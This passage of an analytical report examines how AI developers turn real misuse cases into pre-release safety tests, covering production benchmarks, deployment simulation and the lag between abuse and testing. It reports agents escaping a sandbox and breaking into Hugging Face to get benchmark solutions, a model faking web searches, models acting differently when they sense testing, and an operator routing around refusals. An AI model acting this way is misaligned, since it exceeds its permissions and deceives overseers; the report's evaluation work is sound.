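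Real campaigns don't yet provide a reliable figure to use instead. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) explains that generative AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still an open question whether such campaigns influence public opinion. Reach is easier to observe than belief, but it often depends on things outside the model. The French agency published almost 9,000 articles that very few real people noticed, yet it would have looked very successful on a mock network that rewarded output.

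Trials with volunteers could fill part of the gap. Gressel and colleagues showed that a model can gain people's trust over a week of chatting, and a similar trial could test whether a change in political opinion lasts. But the volunteers would probably pay more attention than someone scrolling past a post, and researchers could not ethically try to discourage real people from voting.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise the simulation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The audit is separate from the influence tests, and Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. On a mock network, a model might refuse because it suspects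 a test, or comply because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

### Before release or after

OpenAI has moved away from treating persuasion as something to test for before release. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tracks and what it must do when a model reaches them. The first version, from 2023, included persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, but the April 2025 revision removed it. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

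The revised framework's tracked categories cover only harms that are severe, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, among other conditions. Propaganda fits these conditions badly because its effects are usually slow and nobody has a good way to measure them. This may be why OpenAI dropped it, but that is an inference from the criteria.

There is a good case for relying on investigations. The harm that propaganda does depends heavily on who distributes it and to whom. A tester can't learn this from the model, but investigators can look for the front organisation and the people who run it. Charities, advertisers and honest candidates also want persuasive writing, so a limit on persuasiveness would penalise a model for a skill that most of its users value. Most of the operations that OpenAI tracks never reach many people, which makes them a poor reason to delay a model.

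But a company can do little about a network like CopyCop, whose use of models it probably can't see. A developer can't withdraw a model's files after publishing them, so it has to test the model first. Investigators also tend to arrive late. By the time OpenAI published its findings on Dark Clark, Bolivia's government had already been forced to deny the fake story about the water supply. If a similar story spread the day before an election, banning the accounts a week later would not undo its effect on the vote.

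The arguments for investigation are strongest as objections to setting a pass mark for persuasiveness, and much of Anthropic's testing doesn't need one. A company can check whether its model will help create fake citizens without knowing whether they would fool anyone. It can also measure how much of a campaign the model can run by itself. This matters even if the messages are no more convincing, because an operation that needs fewer staff is cheaper to start and easier to repeat. Both kinds of test seem worth running before release. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must assess harmful manipulation in any case.

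Withholding a model from release because it is too persuasive would require better evidence about its effect on people. Investigators could supply some of that evidence if they recorded the channels through which each operation reached its audience, as well as what its operators asked the model to do. Test writers could then build those channels into the next simulated platform.

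## Test sets drawn from real conversations

Somebody has to imagine what a simulated propagandist would ask for, however realistic the simulation is. A company whose models are already widely used can instead collect conversations that earlier models handled badly, give them to a new model and check whether the answers are better.

The result is a production-derived benchmark with an explicit link to real use. However, its conversations come from general traffic, so it may not include any cases that an investigator has examined.

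### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI calls its version Production Benchmarks. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says OpenAI introduced them because its models were scoring near the maximum on the older tests, so those tests could no longer measure progress. To make the new set hard, OpenAI built it around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. The card describes the conversations as "representative of challenging examples from production data", which doesn't specify whether they are users' own words or rewritten versions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes them more directly as production prompts that previously made a model misbehave.

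A grader checks whether the model's answer contains anything that OpenAI's policies disallow, and the score is the share of answers that don't. OpenAI runs the test without the filters and other safeguards that surround the model in its products, so the score describes only the model's own behaviour. The card for GPT-5.6, from July 2026, includes these scores for OpenAI's main models:

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
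|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 99.0% | 100% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 96.2% |
| Hate and harassment | 80.8% | 94.3% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Self-harm | 92.6% | 98.7% | 91.7% | 94.5% |

Scores in some of these categories are already close to the maximum again. Every model in the table scored at least 98.7% on non-violent crime, the category most likely to include fraud. The extremism scores are consistent with a set of 53 conversations. If the set is that size, the improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol comes from two conversations.

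OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on all of these safety evaluations. The card also covers an agentic version of the test, again modelled on difficult production conversations, in which the model can take actions, for instance through services the user has connected to ChatGPT. The grader judges those actions as well as the final message. This matters for fraud because a model could send a deceptive email and then write a harmless-looking summary. OpenAI found Astra better than its predecessor at recognising harmful requests of this kind and avoiding harmful actions.

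The benchmark's error rates are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use, as OpenAI warns. In the figures Williams and colleagues use, GPT-5.4 gave disallowed answers to 2.9% of the benchmark's prompts about violent wrongdoing. They found such answers in about 16 of every 100,000 turns (model replies) in real ChatGPT traffic, or 0.016%. The benchmark rate is about 180 times higher because OpenAI filled the benchmark with hard cases.

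Scores from different system cards are not comparable. Williams and colleagues take their benchmark figures mainly from the GPT-5.4 card. In those figures, GPT-5.1 fails 16.3% of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but in the GPT-5.6 card it fails 1.0% of what seems to be the same category. OpenAI says that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that it tests the latest versions of its older models.

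### When an old model's failures become the test

Testing a new model on prompts that an old model failed can make the new model look better than it is. Suppose an old model has a 10% chance of failing each prompt, and it fails 100 out of 1,000. If the company builds a test from those 100 prompts, an equally good new model, which also has a 10% chance of failing each one, will pass about 90. This looks like a huge improvement over the old model's original answers, all of which were failures.

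Running the old model again shows the mistake, because it also passes about 90 the second time. OpenAI runs its earlier models on the benchmark alongside the new model, which should remove most of the effect of luck.

Rerunning the old model doesn't remove the effect of lasting weaknesses. Suppose that 50 of the old model's 100 failures were on prompts it gets wrong every time, and the other 50 were bad luck spread over the remaining 950 prompts. When the company reruns the old model on the 100 failed prompts, it fails the same 50 and two or three others, for a score of about 47. The new model has just as many weak spots but in different places, so it still passes about 90.

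| Cause of the old model's failures | Old model, first answers | Old model, run again | Equally good new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Half chance, half lasting weak spots | 0 | 47 | 90 |

In both rows, each model would pass about 900 of the original 1,000 prompts. The test reveals the old model's weak spots but cannot reveal the new model's.

In the Astra card, OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in a separate test, which uses prompts that attacking models wrote to get past the safety training of earlier GPT models. Those earlier models score lower on it, which the card says is to be expected. The effect is harder to see in the Production Benchmarks, where GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in three of the five categories above. This may be because OpenAI drew the cases from even older models or from several at once. The cards refer only to "existing models",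 so readers can't tell which comparisons are fair.

A company could reduce the problem by selecting prompts that any of several unrelated models had failed. It could also test the new model on a random sample of conversations, which favours neither model.

### Replaying past traffic

Deployment simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues developed at OpenAI, starts with a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations. The researchers cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. If 20 out of 100,000 replies help with violent crime, the researchers forecast that the new model will do this at the same rate after release. They later check the forecast by running the same graders on the new model's real conversations.

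The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their final forecasts after the model's release but before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

The forecasts were usually right about whether a problem would become more or less common. Among kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, and the Production Benchmarks in 7. This comparison is slightly unfair to the benchmarks, because three of their six misses were on extremism, where every model involved had a perfect score and the benchmark couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was still more accurate, with 9 of 10 correct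 compared with 7 for the benchmarks.

Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each problem would be as common as in the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation, partly because many rates hardly changed. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

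Models also struggle to tell replayed conversations from real ones. A detector model asked to identify tests flagged 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones, but at least 98.9% of conversations from a range of conventional tests. Those tests covered capability and the model's own misbehaviour, so the rate might be higher or lower for tests that use scripted fraudsters or simulated propagandists. Being hard to detect is likely to become more valuable, since OpenAI has found, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that its newest flagship shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested than the previous one.

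### Forecasting harmful answers

Nine of the 20 problems in the study concern the model's own conduct, such as inventing facts or lying about its use of tools. The other eleven are kinds of disallowed content. Two of these, violent and non-violent wrongdoing, are closest to misuse, and they had mixed results (the figures are disallowed answers per 100,000 turns):

| Model | Violent, forecast | Violent, actual | Non-violent, forecast | Non-violent, actual |
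|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 14.3 | 19.7 | 21.3 | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2 | 24.9 | 22.3 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 12.0 | 11.4 |

The perfect match for violent wrongdoing in GPT-5.4 must be partly luck, because the forecast for the previous model was too low by a factor of four and predicted a fall when the rate rose. The Production Benchmarks did worse, predicting the wrong direction of change in violent wrongdoing for all three models.

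OpenAI has since used the method before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. It forecast about as much disallowed content on average as for GPT-5.5, with a significant increase only in sexual content. To check the simulation's quality, OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's traffic with GPT-5.5 itself. The simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2.

These forecasts therefore cover some of what misusers ask for, but they predict how the model will answer, not how many people will try to misuse it. Suppose 100 out of every 100,000 turns ask for help with a crime. If the old model helps with 20 of them and the new one with 10, the forecast halves even though just as many people are asking. The count also gives a flawed shoplifting plan the same weight as a plan for a massacre. None of the 20 categories is specifically about hacking, fraud or influence operations.

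The method assumes that people will ask the new model for the same things as the old one. This is reasonable for a modest upgrade, but Williams and colleagues warn against relying on their results when a model gains major new abilities. The replay also stops after one reply, so it can't show what a user would do after a refusal. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the researchers' estimates, but these were averages over all users, and persistent attackers are too few to affect an average much.

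A random sample can easily miss rare events. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. The espionage campaigns and ransomware thefts in the threat reports are probably rare enough to be missed in this way. A company could oversample suspicious conversations and then correct its estimate for the oversampling, which Williams and colleagues suggest as future work.

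Agent sessions are harder to replay because they depend on files and websites that may have changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is supposed to prevent. The researchers therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses. Given the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool use, it produced sessions that another model could not distinguish from real ones.

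So far, OpenAI has used this technique to study the agent's own misbehaviour. The study drew on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The Astra card reports a similar simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Replaying an intrusion like the GTG-1002 campaign would require records of how the victims' systems responded. The model's provider might have these records in its logs if the agent ran the tools itself.

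### Whose conversations these are

Privacy rules limit which conversations a company can replay. OpenAI's study used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. It left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, API requests, and traffic from OpenAI's programming agent (except in the experiment with employees). It also excluded conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. Software removed names and other identifying details from the remaining conversations before the researchers used them, and the researchers published only overall rates.

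These protections are sensible, but they probably exclude many of the people a misuse test should cover. Attackers who connect a model to hacking tools usually need the API or a coding agent. A careful criminal can also turn off data sharing in the settings. The replay would miss such a person even if the company had already caught them, which adds to the bias in what providers detect. OpenAI does not say in its system cards whether the same exclusions apply to the Production Benchmarks.

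Removing identifying details can also change the test. Without the ten names, a conversation like the one in the Chinese police academy case might look like an abstract discussion of policing, and a model that would refuse a request listing real people might answer it.

The people who remain in the sample ask for very different reasons. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone asking how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person could be planning a celebration, doing schoolwork or building a bomb. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. The benchmark scores answers by the same standard, so it doesn't need to establish who was asking.

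This is practical, but the score combines failures that need different remedies. A person considering suicide needs a supportive reply, a careless student needs a warning, and someone planning an attack should get no useful help. OpenAI's tests for users under 18 also draw on production conversations, including ones about eating disorders and dangerous challenges, where the user is usually the person at risk. A category such as self-harm is a poor measure of misuse, and even "violent illicit behaviour" may include conversations with novelists, worried relatives and people testing what the model will say.

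Context can help to separate these groups. The Astra card describes difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which a harmful purpose is typically clear only from the whole conversation. OpenAI also ran these with a safeguard that combines warning signs from a user's different conversations. A company making a misuse benchmark from ordinary traffic could go further and select conversations from accounts that its investigators had banned. The sample would no longer be random, but there would be far less doubt about the users' intentions.

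### Checking a test that nobody else can see

OpenAI can't simply publish a benchmark made of its users' conversations. Secrecy also keeps test items out of models' training data, which is why Gray Swan, an outside company, keeps the items private for its public record of safety results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. But when a developer keeps its test private, outsiders have to trust it on points that could change the result, including which failures it selected, how it treated borderline answers, and how many of the prompts came from people with bad intentions.

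Public conversations offer a partial way around this. WildChat contains anonymised ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users agreed to release in exchange for free access. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three GPT-5-series models. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for an outsider with no other data, but few professional criminals would probably agree to have their conversations published, and the collection is too old to show how people use agents.

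Outsiders can also write their own tests. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces an index that combines four public tests with one of Artificial Analysis' own. The index measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Anyone can inspect the public tests, but developers can also train on them.

Testers with early access can prompt changes to a model before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says the biosecurity group received the model three weeks before launch. With OpenAI's external filters turned off, an early version rarely refused requests in SecureBio's benchmark on evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public would probably have been protected anyway.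 SecureBio could find the weakness because it had its own questions and did not need to see OpenAI's.

An outside benchmark can show that a model has a problem, but it can't confirm OpenAI's private scores. To let others check those scores, OpenAI could allow an auditor to read a sample of its private benchmark under a confidentiality agreement, or publish the share of prompts that came from accounts it had banned for misuse.

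## How long it takes for abuse to reach a test

A tester can copy an attacker's method only after somebody has used it, so tests based on real misuse are always somewhat out of date. The lag, from the first real use of a method to the first pre-deployment evaluation that covers it, has four parts:

- from first use to detection
- from detection to a finished investigation
- from the investigation to a new test
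- from the new test to the next release that uses it

Outsiders can reliably date only the end of the last part, because companies publish a system card when they release a model. Outsiders seldom learn when somebody wrote the test. Threat reports occasionally give clues about the first part, but most cases have no start date. In one extortion case in Anthropic's September report, the attackers used a stolen AI key for about three weeks, so nobody had cut it off in that time.

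The date of a threat report is a poor substitute for the missing dates. A case that Anthropic stopped in December 2025 appeared about nine months later, in the September 2026 report, which also included a case from only a few weeks earlier, in late August. Test writers inside the company may hear about a case much earlier than the public does. Anthropic lists six steps in its investigators' work, and sharing comes last, after helping to improve safeguards.

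Suppose an attacker first uses a method on 1 January. The company detects it on 1 April, finishes investigating in mid-May, has a test ready on 1 August and releases its next model on 1 September, so the lag from first use to release is eight months. If the company published the case on 1 July, an outsider comparing the threat report with the system card would see a gap of only two months. The outsider could also overestimate the lag. If the company had already been running the test for a year, there would be no lag, but the dates would still suggest that the case had prompted the test.

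### Five methods and their tests

For each method of abuse, the table compares the date of the first public report among the cases covered here with the date of a document that mentions a test covering the method at least partly. The gaps measure the time between these documents, and any of the tests may be older than the document that mentions it.

| Method | Public report of misuse | Test | Gap | Link |
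|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion through a coding agent | August 2025 | Malicious use of Claude Code, by February 2026 | 6 months at most | Inferred, loose match |
| Mostly autonomous espionage | November 2025 | Google DeepMind's simulated whole attacks, November 2025 | None | None inferred; the test probably came first |
| Influence work that looks like office work | June 2026 | Anthropic's sixteen scenarios, September 2026 | 3 months | Inferred |
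| Influence campaign run by the model itself | No clear case | Anthropic's mock social network, April 2026 | Test came first | None |
| Weapons engineering | September 2026 | Anthropic's new weapons evaluations, September 2026 | None | Stated, but only as parallel work |

The first row depends heavily on what counts as covering a method. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, lists a test for malicious use of Claude Code, the coding agent the extortionist had used. By September the test had 61 prompts that the model should refuse, such as requests for malware or for software that secretly monitors someone. These requests are openly harmful and could have come from many different cases, and none of the examples Anthropic gives involves extortion.

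Anthropic's automated attacker is a closer match. It is a model that makes up to 400 calls to the tested model to try to get enough help to finish a crime in a sandbox. Its tasks include encrypting a victim's files, shutting down backups and stealing data on a large scale. If this is the first test that really covers the method, the gap between the documents is at most 13 months, from August 2025 to September 2026, and the true gap is shorter because Anthropic had reported an earlier version of the test.

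In the espionage row, Google DeepMind's 13 simulated attacks appeared in the same month as Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 campaign. An outside company had helped prepare them, which must have taken time, so they are very unlikely to be a response to that account. Anyone who knew how human hackers work could have predicted that a model would eventually link the stages of an attack. By September 2026, Anthropic had found models being used this way among every class of attacker it investigated. A developer that started work on a test only after the case was published would have had about ten months before the method was that widespread.

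The mock social network was also ahead of the attackers. In April 2026 Anthropic was already testing whether a model could run a whole influence campaign, while the best-known Russian operation that OpenAI reported six months later used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork. Tests therefore don't have to lag far behind abuse when a test writer can imagine the method, but tests for less obvious methods, such as using a model for paperwork, may have to wait for a real case.

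The last part of the lag, the wait for a new model to test, is probably short at the largest companies. Anthropic published system cards for new models in February, April, June, July, September and November 2026, so the wait after finishing a test would rarely have been more than about two months. At a developer that releases one model a year, it could be almost a year.

### A test that followed an accident

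In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No human intended the break-in, so it was an accident, not misuse. It is still a useful comparison because OpenAI turned it into a pre-deployment evaluation and published enough dates to work out how long most of the steps took.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires a model to turn software flaws into working exploits. Some of the tasks were extremely hard or impossible. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents escaped their test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might have the solutions, and broke in to get them.

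For the new test, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag in the software around each one. A model that goes after the second flag is attacking the test's own infrastructure, much as the agents had done. The link to the incident is explicit: OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls the test "informed by the Hugging Face incident". OpenAI used it on GPT-6 Astra before releasing the model on 3 September. The dates come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

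| Part of the lag | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to detection | 11 July to 19 July | 8 |
| Investigation and writing the test | 19 July to 26 August at the latest | 38 |
| Test to release | 26 August to 3 September | 8 |

The total lag was 54 days if counted from the break-in, but 100 days if counted from 26 May. On that date, agents had already reached the internet through a server that was supposed to supply them only with software packages. An internal team noticed some of this activity at around that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to agents working on ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI did not recognise the problem until 54 days after 26 May.

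OpenAI accepts that some of these early signals could have led to an earlier response. They are also evidence of a delay that the four parts don't show, which occurs when people detect something but don't realise that it needs an investigation. The same could easily happen with misuse. For example, an analyst might ban an account for spam without noticing a new kind of fraud.

The 38 days in the middle are understandable given the amount of evidence. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that helped investigate, counted about 1,200 agents that had sent more than 70,000 messages and files to one another. OpenAI also had to secure its own systems, and paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It had blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July, so it presumably could not try a test based on it until it had a safer place to run the test.

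Even so, most misuse cases would probably take longer. OpenAI ran the agents itself, so it had their logs and didn't need to work out who was behind them. It gave Redwood Research more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which would be much harder to do with customers' conversations. OpenAI could also adapt an existing benchmark, and a major release was weeks away, partly because the company had delayed it to strengthen the safeguards. The break-in was also an emergency that involved teams from across the company, and a new kind of romance scam is unlikely to get the same attention.

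### How far a method can spread in the meantime

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows why the length of the lag matters. Suppose a method's share of all misuse doubles every m months, and the lag is L months. During the lag, the share grows by this factor:

Growth = 2^(L/m)

If a method's share of misuse doubles every three months, a method that accounted for 2% of misuse when somebody first used it would account for 16% by the time a test covered it nine months later. If the company cut that lag to six months, the share would reach only 8%. At this growth rate, each month saved lowers the final share by about a fifth, whichever part of the lag it comes from, so a company should start with the part that is easiest to shorten.

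The result depends heavily on the doubling time, and there is little public evidence about it. In the dataset of banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, the share at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56% between two halves of a year. If that growth were steady and exponential, the doubling time would be about eight months, and a nine-month lag would mean growth by a factor of about 2.2 instead of eight. But these figures measure how risky the accounts were, not how fast a single method spread.

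The model also doesn't work for methods that are already common. A method with a 20% share can't grow eightfold, because it would then account for 160% of misuse.

The growth factor also doesn't measure the harm that a late test causes. A company can ban accounts and update its filters as soon as it understands a method, without waiting for a test. But if the test is late, the company may release a new model without knowing that it is weak against a method that has become common since the last release.

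### Ways to shorten the lag

The wait for the next release is the easiest part of the delay to eliminate, because a company can run a new test on models it has already released. This wouldn't be a pre-deployment evaluation, but the company can still respond to the results by tightening its filters or restricting access.

Retesting also covers the models that attackers use. Almost all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved models weaker than Fable and Mythos, so if the company ran a new test only on its latest flagship, it would miss most of the models those attackers used.

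Anthropic reruns some tests on older models when it prepares a new system card. In September, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests in the Claude Code test, and Opus 5, released in July, refused 83.6%. The test has 61 prompts with ten attempts at each, so Opus 5 failed to refuse about 100 times and Mythos 5.1 about 59 times. Anthropic ran both models without the extra safeguards that may protect its products, so the figures show which model relies more on those safeguards but not how often an attacker would succeed.

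A company that keeps testing its released models also needs to decide which results require action. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked on this with Redwood Research and others. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example, a hypothetical developer asks red-teamers to get past its safeguards and estimates how much effort this takes. Testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so the developer tests them separately and combines the results.

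The developer then enters the effort, the results of capability evaluations and a threat model into an uplift model, which estimates how much real misuse the safeguards prevent, and so how much risk remains. After release, the developer keeps updating the estimate by testing repeatedly or paying people who report new ways past the safeguards. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the developer has to improve the safeguards or change how it offers the AI model.

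Suppose 200 people a year want a model's help with a serious attack. Getting past the safeguards takes 40 hours, and 5% of them would persist that long, which leaves 10 people. Then somebody publishes a method that takes four hours, and 40% would persist, which leaves 80. A developer that had set its limit at 30 people would have to act at once, even if its next release was months away.

The main advantage of this approach is that it bases the response on the risk rather than the release schedule. It also makes the developer choose a limit before knowing the result. However, the calculation is only as accurate as the guesses about how many attackers there are and how long they persist. Investigators can help estimate both because they see what people do after a refusal, but their cases are a biased sample. AISI presents the method as one option and expects developers to adapt it.

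OpenAI does some of this, though it doesn't describe a numerical estimate of risk. Before releasing Astra, it checked that the model could withstand the jailbreaks found in earlier testing, and began a new round of attacks with its latest automated red-teamers. It also has a programme that investigates new findings around the clock. To shorten the first part of the lag, OpenAI now uses automated monitors to read its agents' reasoning while they work, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying action. It says this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI tuned the system after it knew what to look for.

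Writing the test is harder to speed up. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, one model investigates a target model in about 4,100 sessions, covering both misuse and the target's own misconduct. The sessions run automatically, but they start from about 2,100 scenario descriptions that people wrote mostly by hand. A model could draft such descriptions from an investigator's case file for an expert to correct, which might cut the work from weeks to days.

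A test can also copy a case too closely. Anthropic starts some of the audit's sessions from real internal ones, but only sparingly, because the test can become too specific to one situation. The earlier part of the conversation also comes from a different model, so it may look unnatural to the model continuing it. An automated writer should therefore keep the attacker's aim and methods but vary the target, the wording and the order of the requests.

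Tests can be written much faster for some subjects than for others. OpenAI built a benchmark from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The flaws all became public between June and August 2026, and the results were ready by 1 September. A computer can check whether an exploit works, but an expert has to judge whether a friendly message helps a fraudster.

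### When a new test breaks the comparison

Frequent changes to a test make it harder to tell whether models are improving. Suppose Model A refuses 90 out of 100 harmful requests. The testers then replace 30 of the requests with new ones based on recent cases, and Model B refuses 80 out of 100. The lower score could mean that Model B is worse or that the test is harder. If the testers run Model A again and it refuses only 70 of the revised 100 requests, they know Model B is better.

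Anthropic took this approach with its automated attacker. Before testing Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven, upgraded the model that checks for cheating and settled on eight runs per model. It then retested Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 under the same conditions. Readers can compare the four models' results in the September system card with each other, but not with results in earlier cards.

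Rerunning the old model can still put it at an unfair disadvantage, as it can on test sets built from old failures. Gray Swan's benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, uses attacks from public competitions. Competitors often tailor their attacks to the models they are given, so Anthropic now leaves those models out of its results. Excluding them allowed Anthropic to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks, but also removed some older models from the comparison.

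Even a new test can produce several baselines. OpenAI published three figures for how often GPT-5.6 Sol went after the planted flags in the test based on the Hugging Face incident. The figure was 56% on 1 September, 55.4% in the system card two days later, and 48.2% in the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI doesn't explain the differences. They hardly matter for Astra, which never went after the flags, but a third model that scored 50% would be below Sol on the first two figures and above it on the last.

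When a company is deciding whether to release a model, an up-to-date test is more useful than an unbroken series of scores. The company needs to know whether the model resists the methods attackers use now, and a perfect score on last year's methods can't show that. But it also needs to know whether its safeguards are improving over the years, which requires some tests to stay the same. It can learn both by keeping a fixed set of tasks alongside a changing one and reporting the two scores separately.

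OpenAI's exploit tests for Astra show the benefit of testing on recent flaws. On the original benchmark, ExploitBench, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. On new flaws from June to August, they scored 39.0% and 5.5%. The old scores alone would have made GPT-5.6 Sol look much closer to Astra than it was on the recent flaws. The old benchmark is still useful for comparing Astra with other models that have taken it, such as Claude Opus 5, which scored 70%.

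## Whether tests built on past attacks prepare for new ones

A company that updates its tests every month still tests each new model on what people did with older ones. Goldstein and Sastry call this problem projection. The way people use one system today may not carry over to other systems or to the future, because people's intentions and the systems' abilities both change. The objection to tests built on past cases has three premises:

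1. The recorded cases involve models older than the one under test.
2. Attackers change their methods when defences improve.
3. A more capable model allows methods that no record contains.

If all three are true, a model could pass every test built on past cases and still be dangerous.

### Older models, familiar techniques

Most of the cases do involve older or weaker models. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes almost no misuse of its Fable and Mythos-class models. The company may have missed some attackers, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

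The safeguards may have worked. They confined the bird flu researcher to weak models, and when Anthropic retired one of these, the researcher moved to another. Limited access may also have helped. Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are closed to the general public, although Chinese labs copied its public models on a huge scale. A third possible explanation is that little time had passed, since Fable 5 came out only in June 2026 and the reported cases end in August.

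Each explanation leads to a different forecast. If the safeguards kept attackers away, misuse should stay low for as long as they hold. If restricted access kept them away, misuse will probably appear once models of similar ability are easy to get. If attackers just had not tried yet, misuse will appear anyway. Counting blocked attempts on Fable would help to tell these explanations apart. Many blocked attempts would point to the safeguards, while very few would point to restricted access or to attackers not having tried yet.

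Cases from older models can still be useful if attackers still want the same things. Guru and colleagues found that the most common techniques among banned accounts barely changed between March 2025 and March 2026, even though Anthropic released several stronger models that year. Tests based on the first six months of data would have covered most of what happened in the next six.

However, the method partly explains the stability. The researchers matched every observation to an entry in MITRE's catalogue. The catalogue had no entry for an AI agent running an attack on its own, so they would have recorded such an attack as a set of old techniques. The accounts also became riskier over the year, as more people used the model inside a victim's network. This suggests that tests of single techniques go out of date more slowly than tests of how much of an attack the model can run unaided.

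### What attackers change and what they keep

Plenty of evidence shows that attackers adapt. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that gave covert access to AI models to virologists in countries where the company doesn't offer its service. A filter had blocked a grant application for research into making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

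The operator then changed the platform so that biology requests went to other companies' more permissive models. The platform had its own pre-deployment test, which sent it requests that Claude would normally refuse and failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the operator had described as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

The operator changed its accounts and its choice of model, but the virologists were still working on the same virus. A test of whether a model will help with that research would have stayed relevant, while a test that copied the operator's way of getting access would have been out of date within weeks. Having to adapt also sets attackers back. The bird flu researcher kept working, but Anthropic judges that the weaker models helped far less than a stronger one would have.

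The objection is hardest to answer when models gain new abilities. In another biology case, a customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 write an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The model supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The bird flu researcher had received mostly clerical help over several weeks. A test based on the bird flu case might check only whether a model will tidy data and edit text, which would not show that a newer model can design the study.

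Some attack methods that are new to AI misuse are already established among human hackers. Guru and colleagues noticed that their data, which end in March 2026, contained relatively few attacks on cloud systems, though these are common in ordinary hacking. By September, Anthropic had reported such an attack by the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. A tester could have anticipated this by listing the methods skilled human hackers use and crossing off those AI users had already adopted. The remaining methods are reasonable guesses about what comes next, and they are based on real attacks.

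The objection is therefore right that passing these tests doesn't show that a new model is safe, but other tests can't show this either. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Failing a test is much more informative, because a model that fails a test built on a real case will help with something that at least one attacker has wanted to do.

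### Follow the attackers or follow the model

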